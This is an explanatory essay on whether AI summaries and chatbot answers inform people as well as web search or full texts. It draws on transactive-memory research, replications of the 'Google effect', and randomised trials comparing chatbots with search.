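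Whether summaries leave people better informed overall depends on who reads them. In the invented quiz from earlier, people scored 7 after searching, 4 after a summary and 2 after reading nothing. Suppose that without a summary, one in ten casual users and eight in ten news lovers would have searched, and the rest would have read nothing. Casual users would then have averaged 2.5 and news lovers 6, so the summary raises casual users' average by 1.5 points and lowers news lovers' by 2. If these were the only two groups reading it, the summary would raise the overall average only if casual users made up more than 57% of readers. The same summary could therefore raise the average on a search page that everyone uses and lower it in an app that mostly attracts keen readers.

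To measure this, a randomised test like the field experiment on AI Overviews would have to record everything people read over several weeks, not only their clicks on the search page. It would also have to report results separately for light and heavy readers, because an average could hide a gain for one and a loss for the other. The UK trials of political knowledge compare chatbots with web search, but many people who search because a researcher told them to would not have searched at home. A third group given no instructions would show what such people would otherwise have known.

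Even an experiment that runs for a few weeks may be too short to show whether summaries replace reading. A person who reads nothing today may have lost the habit after two years of getting quick answers, but an experiment that starts now would treat them as someone who had no reading for summaries to replace. Only a study that follows the same people for years, starting before they rely on summaries, could detect that loss.

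## The view that knowledge can be held by a group and its tools

Supporters of a third view think critics and defenders of AI summaries are wrong to focus on how much one reader knows after closing the page. Nobody knows how to do everything that a city does, yet the city works because people know whom to ask. On this view, a tenant who can find the right answer about a rent rule in ten seconds may know enough, even if they would fail a quiz on it the next morning. The tenant still has to know where to find the answer and whether to believe it.

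### Transactive memory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues introduced the idea of transactive memory in 1985, starting with couples. One partner may keep track of the bills and the other of relatives' birthdays, and each can use the other's knowledge by asking. Each partner therefore needs a directory, a rough record of who knows what. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (*Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, 1991) compared this arrangement to separate computers that share memory because each stores a short index of what the others hold.

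People start building a directory for a stranger from stereotypes about age or sex. Partners later agree on who will handle something, learn what the other is good at, or notice who heard a piece of news first. Directories can go out of date, so Wegner argued that a group's memory works well only if members keep learning who knows what, pass new information to the right person, and plan how to find it again.

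Wegner and colleagues tested the idea on 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months. They kept some couples together and paired other participants with a stranger from another couple. Each pair silently studied 64 sentences on seven topics, such as science, food and television, and tried to remember a key word or phrase from each. The researchers told half the pairs which partner was the "expert" on which topics. Each person then separately wrote down what they remembered. The table gives the number of items that at least one member of the pair recalled.

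| | No topics assigned | Topics assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Dating couples | 31.4 | 23.8 |
| Strangers | 27.6 | 30.1 |

Couples remembered more than strangers when no topics were assigned, and far more than the 18.9 items that each partner recalled alone. They did worse than strangers when topics were assigned. The researchers attribute this to the assigned topics interfering with an unspoken arrangement that couples already had and strangers mostly lacked.

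The couples did slightly better than the strangers because each partner remembered more, not because they divided the work better. Two people who each recall 18.9 of 64 items without coordinating should have about 5.6 items in common by chance, and the dating couples had about 6.4. Their poor results with assigned topics are better evidence that they had a system of their own.

Other psychologists have studied teams, such as groups assembling radios. They measure how far members specialise, how smoothly they work together and how much they trust each other's knowledge. Researchers now use the same three measures for people who work with AI.

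### Search engines as a memory partner

In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) used four experiments to test whether people treat computers and the internet as a memory partner.

In the first experiment, participants answered a block of easy trivia questions and a block of hard ones. After each block, they saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to identify the colour while remembering a six-digit number. People tend to be slower at this when the word is already on their mind. Participants were slower with computer words such as "Google" and "modem" than with other words, especially after hard questions. The researchers concluded that people who don't know an answer start thinking about computers.

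In the second experiment, participants typed trivia statements into a computer. Half believed that it would save the statements and half that it would erase them. Those who expected it to erase them recalled more, and an instruction to remember the statements made no clear difference. In the third experiment, each participant had both saved and erased statements. Participants recognised statements better when they thought the computer had erased them. However, they were better at remembering that a statement had been saved than that one had been erased.

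In the fourth experiment, the computer put each statement into one of six folders with names such as "facts" and "data". Participants named the right folder more often than they recalled the statement itself. This comparison favoured the folders, because participants got a hint about the statement when asked for its folder and had a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly, but had to recall the statements without a hint.

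### What replicated

Later researchers did not reproduce the first result. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments and reproduced the results of 13. They tested only the first of the four Google experiments, with 104 people and then with a combined sample of 234, and found no significant effect either time.

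Sparrow objected that the replication differed from the original. Camerer's team had shown each word several times and had asked people to remember one number for a whole block of words, while the original used a new number for each word. Sparrow also thought the list of computer words was obsolete, because the original experiment dated from 2006. Camerer's team had asked the original researchers for materials but received none.

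Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, repeated the experiment with these objections in mind. The new version used up-to-date words such as "WhatsApp" and "smartphone", a new number for each word and no repeated words. Hesselmann tested 117 people in Germany and analysed the 89 closest in age to the original students. After hard questions they took 821 milliseconds on computer words and 825 on other words, with no sign of the delay. The data were about five times more likely if the effect didn't exist than if it did. Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty*, also failed to replicate the effect.

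The finding that people remember less of what they expect a computer to keep has held up better in replication. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, reproduced it twice, the second time across ten topics of trivia. But the effect appeared only when a practice round had shown participants that the computer saved files reliably. When the practice round showed that saving was unreliable, they remembered saved and deleted facts about equally well. This is what the view would predict, since it makes sense to rely on a tool to store information only if the tool is reliable.

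These experiments show less about the internet than their nickname, the "Google effect", suggests. The Psychologist, a British magazine, pointed out that the 2011 study did not involve the internet, and that people might have remembered just as little after writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend. That counts against the claim that Google has changed human memory, but not against Wegner's idea, which was originally about people relying on each other.

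### What offloading costs

Saving a fact instead of learning it is a form of *cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to a tool or another person. People often do this sensibly. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants learned word pairs and could save some of them on a computer. They tended to save the hardest pairs, and did better on the test when they could use what they had saved. Choosing those pairs required metamemory, a sense of what they would and would not remember.

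*Meta-analytic investigations of the effect of cognitive offloading on memory-based task performance* (2026) combined the results of many such experiments. Offloading helped more when researchers required it than when participants could choose, which suggests that people left to themselves don't get the full benefit. It also brought people's scores closer together. This is consistent with the hope that summaries will help those who know least, but these were memory tasks and, unlike an AI summary, a list of saved words is always accurate.

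People learn less of what they offload. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, participants copied patterns of objects on a screen. Those who relied more on looking back at the original worked faster but remembered less of it afterwards. This matters little to someone who can always look again. People may also lose a skill they hand over, but that is a separate question from whether they remember a particular fact.

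### The extended mind

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Clark and Chalmers made a stronger claim, that a tool can be part of a person's thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can turn a shape mentally, which takes about a second, or press a button, which takes about 0.3 seconds, and they often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant did the same job, most people would call that thinking, and Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

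Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. They argued that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it.

For Clark and Chalmers, a book or website counts as part of someone's mind only under certain conditions. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and believes what it says without checking. He also accepted each fact when he wrote it down, although they were less sure that this was necessary. Philosophers often call such conditions "trust and glue". In *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, White, Clark and colleagues (2025) argue that the conditions don't suit smart homes and classrooms,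 where the technology works in the background without the user consulting it.

An AI summary on a phone is about as easy to reach as Otto's notebook, and some readers believe it without checking. But Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote the entries himself, while the reader of a summary is usually seeing its claims for the first time. Automatic trust makes the summary more like a part of the reader's mind but no more accurate. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, they have shown only that a notebook can hold Otto's beliefs, and Otto has a false belief if the notebook lists the wrong street.

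### Feeling that one understands because others do

People seem to count other people's knowledge partly as their own. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) described invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock, without explaining them. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon and others that scientists did not, then asked participants how well they understood it themselves.

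Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports experiments in which people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first, with 69 people, the average rating was 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when they did not. In the second, with 106 people, it was 1.93 when scientists understood it, 1.63 when they did not, and 1.77 when they understood it but had to keep their knowledge secret. Two larger experiments, with 244 and 257 people, ruled out some other explanations, such as participants rating how easy the phenomenon would be to understand. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the same pattern in China in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, and other researchers have found it with policy proposals.

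Supporters of the substitution claim can cite this result, since participants felt they understood slightly more although they had learned nothing. Other experiments, in which people mistake information from the internet for their own knowledge, raise the same worry. But the average ratings were all near the bottom of the scale, and few people thought they understood glowing rocks well. Ratings also fell when the scientists' knowledge was secret, so participants seemed to be rating partly what they could find out by asking. Someone who thinks knowledge belongs to a community might call that a reasonable answer to a badly worded question. A self-rating doesn't distinguish "I could explain this" from "I could get an explanation".

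### Whether AI summaries meet the conditions

To use a tool in place of memory, a person has to know roughly what it holds, when to doubt it, and how to get back to the source. AI summaries make all three somewhat harder, especially knowing when to doubt.

A directory of who knows what is useful because people know different things. A tenant might ask one neighbour about plumbing and another about the lease. A chatbot will answer questions on either subject, so the tenant has little reason to note what it is bad at, such as questions about a city rule that changed last week. In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly use AI in their work. One complained that "it always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't". The researchers conclude that AI lacks metamemory, or awareness of what it knows, so the user has to keep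 track of what both of them know.

Being able to get back to the source is an easier condition to meet. A summary with a link beside each claim meets it, whether or not the reader follows the links, but a chatbot answer without links does not. Going back to the summary itself is less reliable than opening a saved file, because a model may answer the same question differently the next day.

It is harder to know when to doubt a summary than when to doubt a friend. A friend who isn't sure usually hesitates, and after a few years people know which friends exaggerate. A summary's fluent prose has no such warning signs. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with pocket calculators, which many teachers in the 1970s expected to ruin children's arithmetic. Four reviews of research on calculators and other computer tools in mathematics teaching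 found no general loss of skill. But a calculator does only the calculation, and the student still has to decide what to calculate and what the result means. A language model can do all of this, and its answers take more work to check.

Schooler and Storm's result suggests how the problem might grow. Their participants stopped memorising once the computer had proved reliable. A tenant who always gets the right answer when asking an AI system for opening hours and bus times learns to trust it in the same way. They may then trust it equally on the exemptions in a rent law, where it could be much less reliable. In the experiment, the computer was equally reliable for every fact, so participants were right to carry their trust from one fact to the next.

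Some people do adjust how much they rely on AI. Meske and colleagues' interviewees trusted it to improve the wording of a text whose content they already knew, but checked facts that were new to them. This resembles the difference between Otto's notebook and an unfamiliar summary. The study interviewed 14 experienced users, so it can't show how common the habit is. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking* (2026) describes research linking good results from working with AI to understanding how it produces its answers. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) treats judgments of credibility as governing when students rely on AI and when they check it. Developers could help by marking uncertain claims and showing where sources disagree, but readers would have to learn that the marks are accurate.

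### How much has to be in the head

Critics of this view reply that people need knowledge of their own to judge advice, notice errors and decide what to ask. A tenant who has never heard of exemptions won't ask whether their building is exempt. People also need prior knowledge to understand explanations. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models an explanation as a search for something the listener already knows that can be linked to the new idea. If the search finds nothing, the explanation fails, however much the speaker knows. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, combined earlier studies and found that people who knew more were less susceptible to the effects of relying on the internet.

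Even a little knowledge of a subject can help a reader find mistakes, as an invented example shows. Suppose a person reads 100 summaries, ten of which contain a serious mistake, and has time to check 20. A reader who knows nothing about the subjects can only choose at random, and will catch two mistakes on average. One who knows the basics can check the 20 that look odd, and if those include seven of the mistakes, three go uncaught instead of eight.

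The critics are right that a person can't offload everything, and Wegner never suggested otherwise, since a directory of who knows what is itself knowledge in the head. The knowledge people need is often quite general. The tenant should know that rent laws usually have exemptions and that landlords and tenants' unions will describe the same law differently, but doesn't need to remember that this law exempts buildings less than fifteen years old. Lupia's Californian voters did well knowing little more than the insurance industry's position. However, they also knew whose interests the industry served, and readers of an AI summary have no such obvious interest to allow for.

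The view that knowledge can be held by a group and its tools is weakest for beginners. A housing lawyer can safely use a summary as a reminder, because they will notice a wrong sentence. A first-time tenant doesn't know enough to do this, and is also the person most likely to have read nothing without the summary. The summary may still leave the tenant better informed than a headline would, which is a reason to read summaries but not to treat them as part of one's memory.

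The group also needs people who have read the sources. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that relying on a human expert is acceptable because someone in the community understands the matter and others can question them. If an AI system produces a result that no human understands, the community has a gap in its understanding. Most summaries don't create this gap. Someone wrote the rent measure, for example, and others have studied it. But a gap could open if fewer people did that work because everyone expected a summary to cover it.

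Groups also benefit from members who know different things. Meske and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each person, which can leave larger groups worse off. If every tenant in a building reads a summary that leaves out the exemption, they can't learn about it from each other.

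## What people learn from AI answers compared with web search

The three views differ first on how much people learn from AI answers. Web search is the natural comparison for someone who would otherwise have looked a question up. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or a search engine and compared what they learned. In the largest set of experiments, AI users gained shallower knowledge than web searchers, but in trials on political questions, the two groups learned about the same amount.

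### Advice for a friend

The strongest evidence against AI answers comes from *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), in which marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested a theory about effort and learning on 10,462 people. Someone who follows search links has to choose pages, read them and work out how they fit together, and Melumad and Yun think this work builds deep knowledge. Because a language model does this work for the user, they expected people to learn less from its summary than from links, even if both contained the same core facts.

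*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes seven experiments, most of which had the same design. Participants learned about a practical topic with either ChatGPT or Google for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice on it to a friend. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that the friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden (Hedrih, 2026, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*).

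Across the experiments, AI users spent less time learning than Google users and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into writing their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter, contained fewer facts and were more similar to one another.

One possible reason people gain shallower knowledge from ChatGPT is that it gives everybody much the same information, while people who open different pages read different things. Melumad and Yun tested this with 1,979 people. Each could type only one query, and everyone received the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary in the style of ChatGPT. Those who read the summary still developed shallower knowledge than those who received the links. But the one-query limit also ruled out follow-up questions, which are a chatbot's main advantage over a fixed summary. The result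 therefore applies better to a summary that someone reads once than to a conversation.

The next experiment most resembled an ordinary search. Both groups used Google to read about leading a healthier life, but one saw standard results and the other saw an AI Overview. The AI Overview group again learned less deeply.

Melumad and Yun then showed the advice to other people, who did not know which tool the writers had used. These readers found the AI users' advice less informative and less helpful, and were less willing to follow it. Their judgments are better evidence than the writers' ratings of their own effort, because the readers' opinions of ChatGPT could not have affected them. Still, longer and more original advice can be more persuasive without being more accurate. None of these measures tested the writers' factual knowledge, and those who wrote short, bland advice might have known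 much more than they included.

Participants also had little reason to try hard because, as Hedrih points out, their pay did not depend on how good their advice was. A person who only wants to finish will stop once they have enough to write about, which happens sooner with an AI summary. Someone with a real garden might ask more questions. But Melumad and Yun found the same pattern on topics that mattered to participants personally, so low motivation is probably not the whole explanation.

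### Links that most people did not open

Many AI products now put links beside their answers so readers can check claims or read further. Melumad and Yun tested a version of ChatGPT that gave live web links along with its answer. About 800 people took part, and only about one in four clicked on any link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. People who had links still developed shallower knowledge than those who used standard Google search.

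If opening a link closed the whole gap between the AI answer and a search, but only one reader in four opened one, the average gap would shrink by a quarter. The experiment can't show whether links help that much, because participants chose whether to click, and those who did were probably more curious to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to require a random half of the AI users to open the sources.

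Melumad concludes that once people had a summary, they weren't motivated to dig deeper. The summary may also have given them all they needed for a short letter about gardening. The psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer, who was not involved in the research, told Science News Explores that people could get some of the benefits of a web search by following a chatbot's links or checking its facts. He thinks the experiments show that people don't naturally use these tools as well as they could.

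### AI users said they had learned less

In Melumad and Yun's experiments, AI users said they had learned less than Google users said they had, and they gave worse advice. They reported learning less even when both groups received identical facts, according to New Mexico State University's *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025). This counts against the view that AI makes people feel informed when they aren't, and that this feeling takes the place of acting.

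The result also fits poorly with Nguyen's idea that people stop inquiring when a subject feels clear. If people stopped because they felt they had learned a lot, AI users, who felt they had learned less than Google users, should have continued for longer, but they stopped sooner. Nguyen's idea could still be right, because finding a subject clear is different from feeling that one has learned a lot about it. Someone who reads a tidy paragraph on vegetable gardens may decide that there wasn't much to know, and so report learning little and see no reason to read on. To test this, researchers could ask people how much they think remains to be learned, as well as how much they have learned.

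The timing of these self-ratings weakens them as evidence. According to Science News Explores, participants rated their learning after they had written the advice, and a person who struggles to fill a page may realise how little they know. The quiz in Anspach and colleagues' study of news feeds raised the same problem.

The ratings compare how informed AI users felt with how informed Google users felt, not with how much the AI users knew. AI users could therefore have felt less informed than Google users and still been overconfident, like the summary reader in the ten-question example.

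### Beliefs about political facts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran the main trials on political knowledge with researchers from several other organisations, including the AI company Anthropic. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,858 people in the UK, but only 1,147 of them took part in the trial that compared chatbots with web search.

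Those participants first rated how much they agreed with 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Half the statements were false, and the true ones came from reports by think tanks with differing politics. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and others used a search engine without AI features. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again.

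An invented example shows how this design separates learning from other changes. Suppose that on the topics a person researched, their agreement with the true statements rises by 0.4 points on the seven-point scale and their agreement with the false ones falls by 0.3, a total shift of 0.7 towards the truth. On the topics they didn't research, the shift is 0.1, perhaps because seeing a statement twice makes people think about it. The effect of research is the difference, 0.6. The researchers compared this effect between chatbot users and search users.

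Doing research moved people's beliefs towards the truth, with an estimated effect of 0.26 (interval 0.19 to 0.32). The difference between chatbots and web search was only 0.02, in the chatbots' favour (interval −0.09 to 0.13). These numbers are coefficients from a statistical model of ordered ratings, not points on the seven-point scale, so the 0.02 is easier to interpret as a share of the overall effect of 0.26.

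Luettgau and colleagues decided beforehand to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 either way as negligible. They count their result as support for no difference because the interval contains that whole range. The usual test for equivalence requires the whole interval to fall inside the range, which is impossible here because the interval is more than twice as wide. The trial makes a large difference between chatbots and search unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. If the true difference were 0.09 in favour of search, chatbot users would be missing about a third of the average gain.

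Chatbot users were also slightly faster, taking an average of 17.9 minutes to research both topics, compared with 19.8 minutes for search users. The researchers put the difference at 6–10%.

In the other trial, all 1,711 people used GPT-4o, so it does not compare AI with search. The researchers told some versions of the model to agree with whatever the user already believed, and others to argue for a side chosen at random. People who used these versions ended up with about as accurate beliefs as people who used the ordinary one. Perhaps GPT-4o stayed accurate even when it agreed with users or argued for a side. Or participants' agreement with a short list of statements may be too crude a measure to detect the difference, in which case it might also miss a difference between chatbots and search.

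The measure may also favour both tools because participants had seen the statements before they began their research, so they had a good idea of which claims to look up. A voter researching a ballot measure doesn't usually know which facts will matter.

### Two experiments with a group that got no help

In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey added a comparison that the British trial lacked. They ran two nationally representative survey experiments, one on US crime rates and one on vaccine safety, and randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or no outside help. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned. On both topics, ChatGPT and Google users had substantially the same learning and confidence.

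The group without help represents the many people who would otherwise have read nothing. If an AI answer teaches about as much as a search, people who would have searched score about the same on tests, and people who would have read nothing score higher. In the invented town from the first section, where searchers scored 7 and non-readers 2, an AI answer worth 7 would raise the average by 5(1 − p), where p is the share who would otherwise have searched.

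The calculation changes if AI answers teach somewhat less than search, as Melumad and Yun's results suggest. In the original example, a summary worth 4 lowered the town's average if p was above 0.4, but an answer worth 6 would lower it only if p was above 0.8. Whether AI summaries leave a population knowing less therefore depends heavily on how much less they teach than search.

### Debated topics

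Researchers who study how people learn by searching have asked similar questions in smaller studies. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, asked 194 people to list arguments for and against one of four proposals, such as banning bottled water or requiring school uniforms. Participants researched the proposal with either a search engine or a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. They then listed arguments again and explained their own opinion. The researchers counted each person's new arguments and scored each explanation from 0 to 4 for how coherent it was and how many perspectives it covered.

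They had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures, but they found almost no difference.

| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Reasoning score (0–4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Self-rated learning (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Trust in the information (1–5) | 4.10 | 4.18 |
| Time spent | 5 min 29 s | 7 min 59 s |

The chatbot users took nearly 50% longer. Yu and colleagues suggest that these users may have found the conversation more engaging, or may simply have had long replies to read. Both groups rated their learning the same, unlike in Melumad and Yun's experiments, and their measured learning was also the same. The study therefore found no sign that the chatbot gave people a false sense of having learned.

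The sample was too small to exclude a modest gap. The results are consistent with a true difference in new arguments anywhere from about 0.4 fewer for chatbot users to 0.8 more. The participants were also unusual, since 68% lived in South Africa and 87% had at least a bachelor's degree. GPT-5 mini both answered the participants' questions and scored their answers, which could have favoured people who repeated its points, although a researcher who rescored a sample by hand agreed with its scores almost entirely.

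People who held strong opinions beforehand listed fewer new arguments and reasoned less well, whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The researchers did not set out to test this and regard it only as a lead for later work. If it holds up, people's existing opinions on a familiar debate may matter more than their choice of tool for how much they learn.

### When students have to check

In *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, Ma, Yue and Li (2026) used eye tracking to see whether students look at sources. They told 96 vocational students to verify their information, then assigned 32 each to use AI alone, web search or both. The students who had only AI finished fastest, found the work least demanding and trusted their answers most. They also spent less time looking at evidence about sources, made fewer attempts to cross-check sources and changed their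 answers less often.

The students who used both tools did best, and they also scored higher than either other group on a similar follow-up task. They spent 27.9% of their viewing time on source evidence, and 25 of the 32 tried to check a claim against another source. Within the groups, students who looked more at sources and checked more often tended to score higher, while trust in the answers made no clear difference. Careful students may be better at such tasks anyway, so this doesn't prove that checking caused the higher scores.

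Ma and colleagues' students were told to verify, while Melumad and Yun's participants were free to ignore the links, and three quarters of them did. Combining AI with search may therefore work well for people who have to check their sources but do little for those who don't. Ma and colleagues warn that having both tools available doesn't mean students will choose to make the effort to verify.

The students also kept their assigned tool during the follow-up task, so the scores measure what a student and a tool could do together. The same applies to *Communication-Based Teaching on Childhood Obesity and the Planetary Health Diet*, a medical-education study in which groups answered questions using one assigned source of information. The ChatGPT groups earned 107 points for matching the model answers and the Google groups earned 97, while each added 262 further correct points. People who think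 a group and its tools can hold knowledge together would consider these the relevant scores, but they don't show what people understand after closing the page.

### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because researchers asked people to do different things. Recognising a true statement is easier than recalling the fact unprompted. Suppose two tenants have researched the rent measure, one with a search engine and one with an AI summary. Each recognises eight of ten facts about it, but when they write to a neighbour about the measure, the searcher mentions five facts and the summary reader three. Researchers who asked them to rate statements would find no difference, while researchers who scored their letters would find a large one.

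Which result matters more depends on how people will use the knowledge. A voter may only need to recognise a true claim, just as many of Lupia's Californians only needed to know where the insurance industry stood. A tenant who wants to persuade the neighbours has to explain the measure, which is closer to comprehension. The British trial is therefore weak evidence about comprehension, and the advice in Melumad and Yun's study is weak evidence about factual accuracy.

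This can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues also asked people to write and found no gap. Their choice of topics may be the reason. Most adults have heard the main arguments about school uniforms, which almost any source will repeat, whereas many people know little about growing vegetables, and the useful details are scattered over many websites. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that familiar topics may have left participants with little to learn, and recommend testing newer and more complicated debates. A local rent measure would work, since few participants would know its details.

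How much time people spent also varied between studies. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, AI users spent less time learning than searchers and learned less deeply. In the British trial, chatbot users spent slightly less time than searchers and did about as well. In Yu and colleagues' study, chatbot users spent considerably longer than searchers and also did about as well. The three studies differ in too many other ways to be conclusive, but they suggest that AI answers may teach roughly as much per minute as search does, and that people learn less from them mainly when they stop early. An experiment that gave both groups the same fixed time would test this.

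If the difference in learning comes mainly from time spent, AI answers would suit someone with only five minutes. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?*, a 2024 paper comparing chatbots, search engines and books, notes that searching takes more time and effort as course material gets harder, which can overwhelm students who have little time to spare. These students might learn more from reading a full summary than from starting a search and giving up.

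The studies also differ in size, and smaller studies are more likely to miss small effects. With groups of 98 and 96 people, Yu and colleagues would probably have missed any gap smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores vary. Melumad and Yun's experiment with identical facts had about ten times as many people and could have detected a gap of around 0.13 if its two groups were equal in size. A real but fairly small disadvantage for AI could therefore appear in the larger study and not in the smaller one.

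### Older models and the tools of late 2026

Differences between models don't explain the conflicting results well, though some evidence fits the idea that early models taught badly and later ones teach well. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, had 91 university students research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either Google or ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. They concluded that the chatbot reduced mental effort but made the students' inquiry less deep. GPT-5 mini, the newest model in these comparisons, produced no such loss. But the British trial found no clear difference with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were already old by the time Yu and colleagues ran their study.

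Better models also wouldn't necessarily remove the effect that Melumad and Yun found. In one of their experiments, both groups got the same facts, and the summary readers still wrote poorer advice. If they did worse because they hadn't put the facts together themselves, a more accurate summary would correct readers' errors but give them no more practice at doing so. They might even stop sooner, since they would have fewer reasons to doubt the summary.

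The older trials probably underestimate how accurate today's chatbots are. Luettgau and colleagues note that they did not study the newest chatbots, which can search the web for recent information. Kylan Rutherford, who compared Google with the AI search tool Perplexity, explains in Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth* that when the experiment started, the free version of ChatGPT could not look up new material, so it had no information about events after its training. A chatbot that can search the web should do better on questions about recent events.

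The British trial compared chatbots with a search engine that had no AI features, but many people in late 2026 see an AI summary above the links when they search. They are often choosing between an AI answer on the search page and one in a chatbot. A future trial should therefore include web search both with and without AI summaries.

AI answers also vary between products. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) reported that AI summaries on search pages left false narratives unchallenged more often than search engines did, while chatbots did better than the summaries. Google's AI Overviews debunked the false narratives most of the time, Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to do so most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing summaries for them. Whether a reader learns something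 true or false could therefore depend on which search page they use, and a trial of one product can't show how accurate the beliefs of another product's users will be.

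## What people learn from summaries compared with the full text

A student with an assigned chapter, or a tenant who had already downloaded the city's rent measure, could read the full text instead of a summary. Few experiments directly compare how much people learn from each. Most compare an AI summary with a human-written text of similar length, which measures how well the model writes but not what readers lose when a text is shortened.

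### What condensing removes

A summary has to leave things out, and examples, conditions and disagreement are easy to cut. A 2,000-word newspaper article on the rent measure from the earlier examples might follow one tenant through a rent increase, explain that the 3% cap doesn't cover buildings less than fifteen years old, and quote two economists who disagree about whether the cap will slow construction. A 100-word summary might say only that the measure limits rent increases to 3% a year so that tenants can stay in their homes. Someone who read only the summary wouldn't learn how the cap works in a real case, which buildings are exempt, or that economists disagree about its effects.

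Dropping a condition usually does the most harm, because it changes the claim. "The measure caps rent increases" implies that the measure covers every building in the city, when it covers only some. Summaries of scientific findings have the same problem. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) describes a study by Peters and Chin-Yee that compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific papers with the originals. Most of the models broadened the papers' conclusions, and three of them did so in 26–73% of their summaries.

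Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with expert summaries of the same clinical articles, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for AI. AI overgeneralised less than 4.85 times as often, because odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If experts overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.2 for AI, which is a probability of 55%, a little under three times the experts' rate.

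In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026), 201 people listened to short passages and answered questions about them. Restating the facts raised their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. Interfering material lowered their accuracy and raised the rate at which they accepted false statements from 10.9% to 14.4%. A summary might therefore help readers remember the main points if it cuts interfering material, but make those points harder to remember if it cuts repetition.

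A user's preference for short answers can lead a model to leave out more important information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios in which the model had stored a note that the user was anxious and liked short answers, and the user asked it to keep things simple. Depending on the model, between 23% and 68% of the answers left out information that could have changed the user's decision. Telling the models never to omit such information mostly led them to admit that they had left something out. Having the model first list the essential points without seeing the user's profile, and then write the answer, worked better. This cut the rate from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek, but Gemini, the worst model, still omitted something important 44% of the time.

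### A model of a summary's value

Spitale and Germani's title refers to Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer works out that the answer to the ultimate question is 42, by which time nobody remembers the question. They argue that a very short summary has the same defect, and they express the argument as a formula for the value of a text of length L:

V(L) = R(L) · U(L) / C(L)

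- R(L), *recovery*, is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct from the text. It rises steeply as a very short text gets longer, then levels off.
- C(L), *cost*, is the attention the reader spends. It keeps rising with length.
- U(L), *usability*, is whether the reader can act on the text at all. It stays near 1 as long as the text includes the conditions that make its claims true, and collapses once the text is shorter than a threshold, L*.

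The table applies the formula to the rent article, using invented numbers. The reader is a tenant who reads 200 words a minute and lives in a building finished eight years ago.

| Length in words | Recovery | Usability | Cost in minutes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full article) | 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 1 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
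| 100 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

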